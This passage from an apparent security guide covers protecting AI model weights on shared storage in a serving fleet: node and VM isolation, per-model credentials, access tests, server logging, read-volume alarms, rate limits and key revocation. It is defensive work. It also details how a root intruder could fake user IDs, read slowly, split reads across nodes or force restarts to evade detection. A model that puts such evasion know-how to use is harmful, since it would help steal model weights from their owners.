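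The rule should also control volumes, because a pod definition can name an NFS server and directory directly, without a claim. The Restricted standard blocks this, but it allows volumes supplied by storage drivers, and some drivers accept a server and path from the pod definition. An operator should limit the paths those drivers accept or block the drivers for ordinary users.

These rules stop a pod's author from choosing the owner of `next-large`. They don't affect anyone who has root on the node or can edit the rules.

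#### User namespaces

CNCF also recommends user namespaces, which translate a container's UIDs so that root inside the container is an unprivileged user outside it. An intruder who escapes the container then has less power on the node. With shared storage, the file server must receive the untranslated UID, and the filesystem's client has to support this. NFS clients generally have not, so an operator should test a model load before relying on user namespaces.

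### Moving the boundary off the container

#### Nodes for each sensitivity group

An operator can divide the nodes into groups, for example one for public models and one for customers' private models, and have Kubernetes place each pod only on its group's nodes. If a process then escapes its container, the other pods on that node are no more sensitive than its own.

Placement rules alone don't limit what root can read. The file server also has to treat each group of clients differently, through separate exports, filesystems or nodemaps. In the hypothetical fleet, suppose one group of clients serves the large model and another serves the small ones. On an open share, every client could still read every model, which makes 8,000 client-model pairs. Server rules that match the groups would reduce that to 3,460.

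The labels that steer pods to nodes need protection too. An intruder who controls a kubelet might relabel the node to attract another group's pods. Kubernetes reserves the label prefix `node-restriction.kubernetes.io/` to prevent this, and a kubelet can't change labels with that prefix if the cluster has the matching admission rule turned on.

The main drawback is spare capacity. Idle GPUs in one group can't be used by another, so small groups waste the most. Three or four groups are probably easier to justify than one for each model.

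#### A virtual machine for each workload

A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel, so an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw inside it normally gains root only in that VM. The CERT Coordination Center says VMs confine Copy Fail in this way, and researchers quoted by Cybernews recommend running untrusted programs in microVMs, which are small, fast-starting VMs.

A VM protects other models only if the file server or the host restricts what the VM can mount. If each VM mounts an open NFS share, root inside the VM can claim any UID and read every model, as root on an ordinary node could. The server can restrict a VM that has its own network address and its own export entry. Alternatively, the host can mount the share and pass one directory into the VM, with a firewall to keep the VM from reaching the server directly.

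VMs have flaws as well. AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) describes a bug in the host kernel's networking code that an attacker could reach from inside a VM. The host didn't properly check information supplied with a network packet. A researcher used the bug to leak the host's memory, crash the host and, on his own test machines, run a program on the host as root. The tests covered KVM (the hypervisor built into Linux) and Firecracker, which runs microVMs. The cloud company Vercel reported that the memory leak also worked against its production systems.

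The faulty code had been in Linux for about 18 years. When AlmaLinux published its notice on 16 October 2026, fixed kernels were available only in its testing repository. An operator who relies on VMs therefore has to patch the hosts as urgently as the guests. Still, an intruder who starts in a container inside a VM usually needs one flaw to leave the container and another to leave the VM. This makes VMs safer than containers that share a kernel, though they use some extra memory and complicate access to GPUs.

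#### A filesystem client on the network card

Some servers have a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. The operator can run the NFS or Lustre client on the card instead of on the host. The card mounts the share, holds any keys, and presents one directory to the host as a virtual device.

Suppose node B's card offers only `embed-small`. Root on the host can read that model, but can't change the UID that the card sends, take over the client's network identity or copy its keys. If the host requests `next-large`, the request fails because the card doesn't offer that directory. The inventory then has a row for the card, listing everything the server lets it read, and a row for the host, listing only `embed-small`.

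This works only under certain conditions:

- Root on the host must not be able to reconfigure the card or replace its software. Many cards allow this by default, so the operator has to lock the card and manage it over a separate network.
- The host must have no other route to the file server. Otherwise, root can start an ordinary client and bypass the card.
- The card's software must handle hostile requests safely. PwnEscape came from a host kernel that trusted what a VM told it, and a card that trusts its host could have the same kind of bug.

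The card is also another computer to patch, and it may slow down loading. An operator should time a full model load through it before buying cards for a fleet. If a server already has DPUs, though, running the filesystem client on them is one of the few ways to keep a fast shared filesystem without giving the host's root user control of the client.

### Serving without a mount

A serving node needs to read its model only when it starts. It can fetch that model from object storage, using a credential that works only for that model, instead of mounting a whole library of models.

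NVIDIA's ModelExpress can stream weights from Amazon, Google or Microsoft object storage without a shared filesystem. This allows the bucket to check access to each model separately, though NVIDIA doesn't present it as a security measure.

#### A credential for one model

For `embed-small`, the arrangement could work like this:

1. The operator puts each model in its own bucket folder and creates a role for each folder, with permission only to read it.
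2. The serving pod runs under a Kubernetes service account named `serve-embed`. Kubernetes gives the pod a signed token for that account, which expires after a set time.
3. The loader presents the token to the cloud provider's identity service. The service checks the signature and returns a temporary key for the `embed-small` role, often valid for about an hour.
4. The loader reads the shards with that key. The bucket refuses any request for another folder.
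5. The key expires. If the pod restarts, it gets a new one.

The bucket checks the key, so the UID on the node no longer matters. Someone with root on node B can copy the key and use it elsewhere until it expires, or use the pod's token to request another. Either key gives access only to `embed-small`, which they could also copy from the GPU's memory.

Three mistakes could undo this. Cloud machines often have their own role, which root can use, so that role must not be able to read the model buckets. Anyone who can create pods under another model's service account can get that model's key, so the accounts need separate namespaces with separate permissions. A key for the whole bucket left on the node, perhaps by an old download script, gives access to everything in the bucket.

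In the hypothetical fleet, per-model credentials reduce the 8,000 pairs to 400 without configuring client addresses. But that count holds only if nodes keep the same job. If Kubernetes assigns the small services at random among the 180 smaller nodes, an intruder who stays on one node through ten assignments would see about eight of the 18 small models on average. Keeping sensitive models on their own nodes and rebuilding nodes regularly would reduce this exposure.

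#### Copies left on the node

Ideally, the loader streams weights directly into GPU memory and leaves no file on the node. An engine without such a loader has to download the model to a local disk first. Root can then read that copy, and perhaps copies of models the node served earlier. The operator should delete each copy when its pod ends and, as a further control, encrypt the weight files.

Mounting a bucket is a compromise for engines that expect ordinary files. Google Cloud recommends Cloud Storage FUSE for serving, with a file cache on the node's local disk that fetches parts of a model in parallel. The operator can mount one model's folder with that model's credential, so the mount doesn't expose the rest of the bucket. The local cache holds model weights, so it needs the same cleaning as any other copy.

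Operators can also package models like container images. Qi and colleagues store each model in Harbor, a registry that provides per-model permissions and an audit log of uploads and downloads. Many teams already use these tools. Kubernetes then mounts the model as an image volume, a feature that reached beta in version 1.33 but is off by default before 1.35.

Pods on the same node can share a downloaded model, which saves space, but some versions of Kubernetes may let a new pod use that copy without checking whether the pod has permission to download the model. Preheating copies models to nodes before any pod needs them, so someone with root access to a node may find a model that the node has never served. Operators should preheat each model only on nodes in its sensitivity group.

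Nodes can also pass models to one another. In the system that Qi and colleagues describe, Dragonfly splits a model into pieces that nodes exchange, using 70% to 80% of each node's bandwidth. ModelExpress can copy weights from another worker's GPU memory. Both reduce the load on central storage but turn each node into a small file server. Even a strict bucket policy doesn't cover copies between nodes, so operators should find out what controls which nodes may receive a model.

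#### Start time and cost

Loading without a mount doesn't have to be slower. A single node's network link is often the limit. A 554 GiB model takes about eight minutes to load at 10 Gbps and 48 seconds at 100 Gbps, if the bucket and the loader keep up. NVIDIA's tuned load of the same size from Lustre took 318 seconds across two nodes.

The difference is greatest when many nodes start together, because a filesystem's speed depends on the capacity the operator bought. Suppose all 400 nodes in the hypothetical fleet restart at once and each reads 554 GiB. The table uses the speeds NVIDIA gives for two sizes of Azure Managed Lustre, and assumes a 10 Gbps link on each node for object storage.

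| | Lustre, 16 TiB | Lustre, 128 TiB | Object storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined speed | 8 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 500 GB/s |
| Time until all nodes have loaded | 8.3 hours | 62 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Models that root on a node can read | All 20, unless the server restricts it | All 20, unless the server restricts it | The one it serves |

Google Cloud says its bucket-based designs can exceed 1 TB/s "with proper planning", so 500 GB/s is plausible, but the 1 TB/s figure is a vendor's claim about a well-tuned system. Reading directly from a bucket in another region can be far slower, and took NetEase Games 42 minutes.

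Eight minutes of waiting costs about $3.60 per node at $27.52 an hour, the rate DigitalOcean's Snyder used for an eight-GPU machine. Object storage also has charges for requests and sometimes for moving data between regions. In return, the operator doesn't have to rent a large, fast filesystem just to restart nodes. A fleet that starts many small models throughout the day might still do better with a shared filesystem. DigitalOcean's 15 GB model was running about 45 seconds after the request, so another method could save little time.

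An operator can leave public models on the share, since broad access to them does little harm, and move customers' private models to storage with per-model credentials. The unreleased model can go into a bucket that no serving role can read.

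## Testing the restrictions and watching what is read

The inventory of what root on each client could read comes from configuration files, and one wrong option can make it false, so someone has to try the reads from a real client. The operator also has to keep watching what nodes read, because an intruder can use whatever access a node needs for its work.

### An acceptance test

The testers need written permission from the fleet's owner and a test client. The client should match a real serving node in its software, network and credentials but take no user traffic, and the testers should erase it afterwards. In this example, the client is a copy of node B, which needs only `embed-small`.

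The testers read marker files instead of weights. An administrator puts one in each model's directory, fills it with random text, and gives it the same owner, group and permission bits as the shards. If a restriction fails, the test client receives random text rather than an unreleased model. On Lustre, a marker should be several megabytes long, because some Lustre filesystems keep small files on the metadata server, and reading one would not test the object storage servers.

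The test has seven steps:

1. As the serving account, read the marker in `embed-small`. If this fails, later refusals may only mean that the mount is broken.
2. As root with UID 0, try to read the other two markers and to change the one in `embed-small`.
3. Repeat step 2 under every UID and group that owns a model, and under a UID that nobody uses.
4. Unmount, then try to mount the whole share and each of the other models' directories.
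5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 from an address that the server doesn't list, then from an unused address in another group's range.
6. Start an ordinary pod on the client, with the permissions of a team that deploys models, and try to read the other markers from inside it.
7. Restart the file servers at a quiet time and repeat the test. Repeat it after every policy change and software upgrade too.

The testers should record the exact error each time. "Permission denied" is a refusal, but a timeout may only mean that the server was busy.

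| Result | Likely fault on NFS | Likely fault on Lustre |
|---|---|---|
| The client can't read `embed-small` | Wrong `anonuid`, or wrong owner on the files | Wrong squash number or mapping |
| Root reads other models as UID 0 | `no_root_squash` | `admin` is on |
| Root reads `next-large` as UID 2003 | No `all_squash`, or the export still accepts `sys` alongside Kerberos | `trusted` is on, or UID mapping is off |
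| Root changes a marker | `rw` | `readonly_mount` is off |
| The client mounts the whole share | An export of the parent directory | No fileset |
| An unlisted address can mount | A wide range or an asterisk in the client list | `deny_mount` is off for `default` |
| Another group's address brings that group's access | No network separation | No network separation, and no keys |
| A pod reads another model | A claim for the whole library, or no rule on UIDs | The same |
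| A read works only after a restart | No `mountpoint` option | Nobody restored a dynamic nodemap |

Step 4 would catch the missing fileset in the Lustre Collective's printed recipe. Testing is also needed because Lustre itself can have bugs. The Lustre Wiki's *Lustre 2.17.0 Changelog* lists one that let a dynamic nodemap's primary fileset lie outside its parent's limits, and reviewing the parent's settings would not have revealed it.

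Wrongly refused reads also matter because they stop models from loading. In February 2026, an administrator wrote to the lustre-discuss mailing list (2026) that machines in the `default` nodemap got "permission denied" errors after he turned on nodemaps, although he meant to trust their user IDs. Trying the restrictions on a test client first can reveal such errors before they affect 400 serving nodes.

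### Tests that pass when they shouldn't

The easiest mistake is to test only as UID 0. Root squash makes a read of `next-large` by that user fail, so a hurried tester records a pass without trying UID 2003.

Testing through the application is also misleading. If a tester tries to load `next-large` through vLLM and it fails, the cause may be the container's limited view of the filesystem or the permissions of vLLM's account, and someone with root on the node can bypass both. Except for step 6, the tests should therefore run directly on the node.

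On Lustre, a policy change takes tens of seconds to reach all the servers, according to Vef and Buisson. During that time, a marker on an updated server may be protected while a model on another server is still exposed. Testers should wait a few minutes, compare the settings on every server, and place markers on more than one of them.

A new client can also pass the test while older clients that nobody has remounted keep their previous access. Leaving one test client mounted throughout a policy change will reveal this. The testers should use a new marker each round, or the old client may return a cached copy and make a working restriction look broken.

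These tests all use ordinary paths, so they don't cover forged NFS file handles. For forged handles, the testers should check on the server that each sensitive model has its own filesystem or that subtree checking is on.

### What the servers can log

An intruder with root on a client can stop its logging, edit old entries or read files with a program that writes no log, so logs kept there can't be trusted. Sending entries to another machine as they appear protects those already sent, but the intruder can still falsify later ones. The operator therefore needs logs from the file servers, the cache workers or the network.

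#### Lustre

Lustre can keep an audit trail in its changelogs, which record activity on the metadata servers. An entry can include the UID, the GID and the client's network address, and the log can include refused attempts to open a file. The administrator must enable all record types and register a reader for the log. The nodemap property `audit_mode` then controls which clients' activity Lustre records (Buisson, 2019).

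The log records that a client opened a shard but not how much it read, because the data comes from other servers. Lustre also limits repeated open and close entries to save space.

In *Lustre Audit with Changelogs*, Buisson (2017) found that reading 10,000 files added 20,000 entries to the changelog, and he recommended allowing 125 bytes for each entry. The changelog became the bottleneck when 32 clients saturated the metadata storage. Model loading should put much less load on the changelog because it involves a few large files. If all 400 nodes in the hypothetical fleet opened and closed 87 files each, the number NVIDIA counted for Kimi K2.7 Code, they would add about 70,000 entries, or 8.7 MB.

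Lustre 2.17 adds read and write statistics for each nodemap. These can show that the `embed` group read far more than usual, but not which node did it. To identify the node, the operator can use the counters that Lustre's storage servers keep for each client, or the traffic counters on the network switches.

#### Alluxio

Alluxio's commercial edition logs management operations by default, but the operator has to turn on logging for data access. For a FUSE mount, Alluxio logs when a program opens and releases a file. To keep the log short, it records only whether the program read the file, not each read. The entries may not identify the user, and the FUSE process probably writes them on the serving node, where root could change them.

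The S3 interface, where Alluxio can also enforce access policies, is better for monitoring reads too. Alluxio logs every S3 call, and its log format has a field for response length, so an operator may be able to add up how much each client read.

#### NFS

The NFS server in the Linux kernel counts total requests and bytes, but it has no standard log of who read which file. An operator can measure each node's traffic at the switch or firewall, but this shows only how much data moved, not which model's weights were read.

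Commercial file servers can log more. According to Qumulo's *How Audit Logging Works*, the server sends a message to a separate logging machine for every operation that a client attempts. IBM's *JSON attributes in file audit logging* lists events for opening and closing a file, with the NFS client's address, but not for each read. HPE's *Common Features of Audit Logs for File System, Table, and Stream Operations* explains that the log on HPE's data platform combines repeated reads into one entry, over 60 minutes by default. One entry could therefore represent a single read or a copy of the whole file.

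#### User numbers in the log

Even a server's log can attribute a read to the wrong user. Under AUTH_SYS, if root on node B reads `next-large` as UID 2003, a log of UIDs will show the account that owns the model. The client's address is better evidence, although root can change the address too unless keys or network separation prevent it.

Alluxio's advice differs for its Hadoop interface, where it suggests relying on the user rather than the address, because a client with several network cards may appear under an uncertain address. That works if users log in with tokens, but not if the client just states a user name.

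A mismatch between a request's user ID and its source address is a useful warning in itself. No serving process on node B runs as UID 2003, so even one request with that UID from node B's address should raise an alarm.

### An alarm based on how much a node reads

A serving node normally reads about one model's worth of data when it starts, and very little afterwards. An operator can turn that into a simple rule:

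```
Raise an alarm if
  bytes read since the last start > 1.25 x size of the node's own model
```

The byte count should come from the storage servers or switches, and the start time from the system that schedules the pods, because someone with root on the node could falsify the node's own figures for either.

Suppose a node serves a 554 GiB model and started normally yesterday. It has used 554 GiB of its 692.5 GiB allowance, so 138.5 GiB remains. An intruder then starts copying another model of the same size at 8 GB/s, the full speed of the filesystem in NVIDIA's test. The reads exceed the allowance after 18.6 seconds.

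The alarm may come later, because a monitor has to read the counters. If it checks them every 60 seconds, the alarm comes between 19 and 79 seconds after copying starts. Reading the whole model takes 74 seconds, so the intruder might finish before the alarm. If the monitor checks every 10 seconds, the alarm comes within 29 seconds, by which time the intruder has read at most 38% of the model.

Even the slower alarm is useful if the outbound connection is slow. At 1 Gbps, an intruder could send out less than 2% of the model in 79 seconds.

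#### How a slow reader avoids it

A patient intruder can stay within the allowance. If the node restarts once a day, the count also resets once a day, leaving 138.5 GiB of spare reading each time. The intruder can copy a second model in four days at an average of only 1.7 MB/s. A tighter threshold slows this down but leaves less room for normal variation:

| Margin above the node's own model | Time to reach the threshold at 8 GB/s | Time to copy a second model without an alarm |
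|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 seconds | 10 days |
| 25% | 19 seconds | 4 days |
| 100% | 74 seconds | 1 day |

An intruder with several nodes can split the reading among them instead of waiting. Five nodes could each read a fifth of the model, about 111 GiB, and none would reach the 25% threshold. The operator can add up the excess reading across each group of nodes, but an intruder who reads slowly enough could still keep that excess within the group's normal variation.

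Local copies create another gap. If the engine restarts and loads its model from the node's own memory or disk, the node reads almost nothing from the share. An intruder can then read a complete 554 GiB model without triggering an alarm. Loading from local copies could become more common on Lustre, since *Lustre 2.18 and Beyond* (Dilger, 2026) lists a read-only cache on clients' local drives among the features planned for version 2.18. To close the gap, the operator could compare what a node reads from the server at each start with what it normally reads.

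The rule also misses small models, because nine 15 GB models would fit in the spare 138.5 GiB. It can't detect theft of the node's own model either, because an intruder can copy that model from memory after a normal load.

A second rule, based on file names, covers some of these cases, including slow reads and reads of small models. On a server that logs opens, the operator can raise an alarm whenever a serving node tries to open a file outside its own model's directory, however little it reads. An intruder who could request data directly from Lustre's storage servers might leave no record of an open, but those reads would still count towards the volume.

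#### What causes false alarms

Restarts are the main problem for alerts based on read counts, because an engine that crashes and restarts three times in an hour may read its model three times. Resetting the count at each recorded start prevents most of these false alarms, but it also lets an intruder reset the count by deliberately crashing the engine. Repeated restarts should therefore trigger a separate alert.

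Loaders that read in parallel can fetch the same data more than once. In NVIDIA's example, each GPU's process used 16 parallel streams. A node would read 4,432 GiB if each of its eight processes read the whole model instead of only its part, but it might need to read only 277 GiB if the model were split across two nodes. The operator should therefore base the threshold on measurements of several normal starts with each loader, not on the model's size alone.

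A cache worker also breaks the rule, because it fetches models for many other nodes. It needs its own limit, and the operator has to measure what each serving node reads from the cache. Maintenance can also set off alarms. The checksum test that NVIDIA suggests running after files are rearranged on Lustre reads the entire model again, so whoever runs it should tell the people watching the alarms.

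### Rate limits, bans and revoked keys

An alarm gives the operator a chance to stop the reading. Limiting read speed gives the operator more time to respond, but it also slows nodes that have to start quickly when traffic rises.

#### Rate limits

Lustre limits request rates with a token bucket. The server adds tokens to a client's bucket at a fixed rate, and each request uses one. When the bucket is empty, the client's requests wait. Administrators can set limits by client address, user, group or job, according to the Lustre Wiki's *Lustre NRS Configuration*. The address is the best choice against a hostile root user, because the client supplies the user numbers and job name. Lustre 2.17.0 added permanent rules. Other rules are lost when the server restarts.

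Whamcloud (2018), a company that develops Lustre, pointed out that these limits count requests, not bytes, and that each server applies them separately. To hold each node to 0.2 GB/s across four storage servers with 4 MiB requests, an operator would set the limit to about 12 requests per second on each server. But a client that sends 16 MiB requests could then read at 0.8 GB/s. The operator should therefore base the limit on the largest request that the servers accept, then measure the actual speed.

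Now suppose a traffic peak requires 20 more nodes, each of which has to load a 554 GiB model from an 8 GB/s filesystem:

| Limit | Time until all 20 nodes have loaded |
|---|---|
| None | 25 minutes |
| 0.2 GB/s for each node | 50 minutes |
| 2 GB/s shared by the whole group | 99 minutes |

The limit on each node doubles the wait and costs about $230 in idle GPU time at DigitalOcean's rate of $27.52 an hour. It also increases the time an intruder on one node needs to read another model from 74 seconds to 50 minutes.

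A better arrangement is to remove the limit while a node starts and set a much lower one once the model has loaded. The scheduler would have to change the rules on the file servers each time, and an intruder who could trigger restarts would be able to read at full speed during them. Still, nodes could load quickly during a peak, and slow reads afterwards would barely affect them.

The shared limit in the table requires rules that apply to a whole nodemap. The 2.17.0 changelog doesn't list such rules, and in 2026 the Lustre Collective still described per-tenant limits as missing. The Collective plans to add limits on actual bandwidth and limits that cover all servers together. Dilger also lists a "fairshare" policy that slows clients only when they compete for the server. This policy would help busy fleets share bandwidth, but an intruder who read at a quiet time would still get full speed.

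#### Client bans

A ban refuses every request from a chosen address, even if the client has already mounted the filesystem. Unlike `deny_mount`, it can therefore stop a copy in progress. The client stays connected, so the operator can lift the ban immediately without remounting.

Vef and Buisson presented bans as a feature of version 2.17, but the Lustre Wiki's changelog for 2.17.0 doesn't list them. Before relying on bans, an operator should check that the installed version supports them and try one on the test client. Without bans, the operator can block the node at the switch or firewall, which also works for NFS and Alluxio. Blocking the switch port is useful even with a ban, because a root user on the node might otherwise switch to another address.

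Banning one serving node usually does little harm because its model is already in GPU memory, so it can keep answering requests until it has to restart. Automatically banning a node after an alarm is therefore reasonable. During a traffic peak, though, a badly chosen threshold could trigger bans on 20 nodes halfway through loading. The operator could allow automatic bans on two or three nodes at a time and require a person's approval for any more.

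#### Revoking keys

If an intruder may have copied a Lustre key, banning one node isn't enough. To revoke a group's access, Buisson recommends unloading its key from all the servers and then removing its nodemap. But sessions already open can last for days, so the operator also has to block the suspect node and end any other sessions that might be hostile.

Revoking a key affects every node in the group, because they all share it. In the hypothetical fleet, replacing a key means updating 10 nodes for a small model and 220 for the large one. During a peak, a new node can't mount the filesystem until it has the replacement key. Dilger's plans include letting a server hold several keys, which should allow the old and new keys to work at the same time during a routine rotation. After a theft, the operator would still have to withdraw the old key at once. Smaller groups with separate keys would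 limit how many nodes lose access, and the operator can prepare replacement keys before an emergency.
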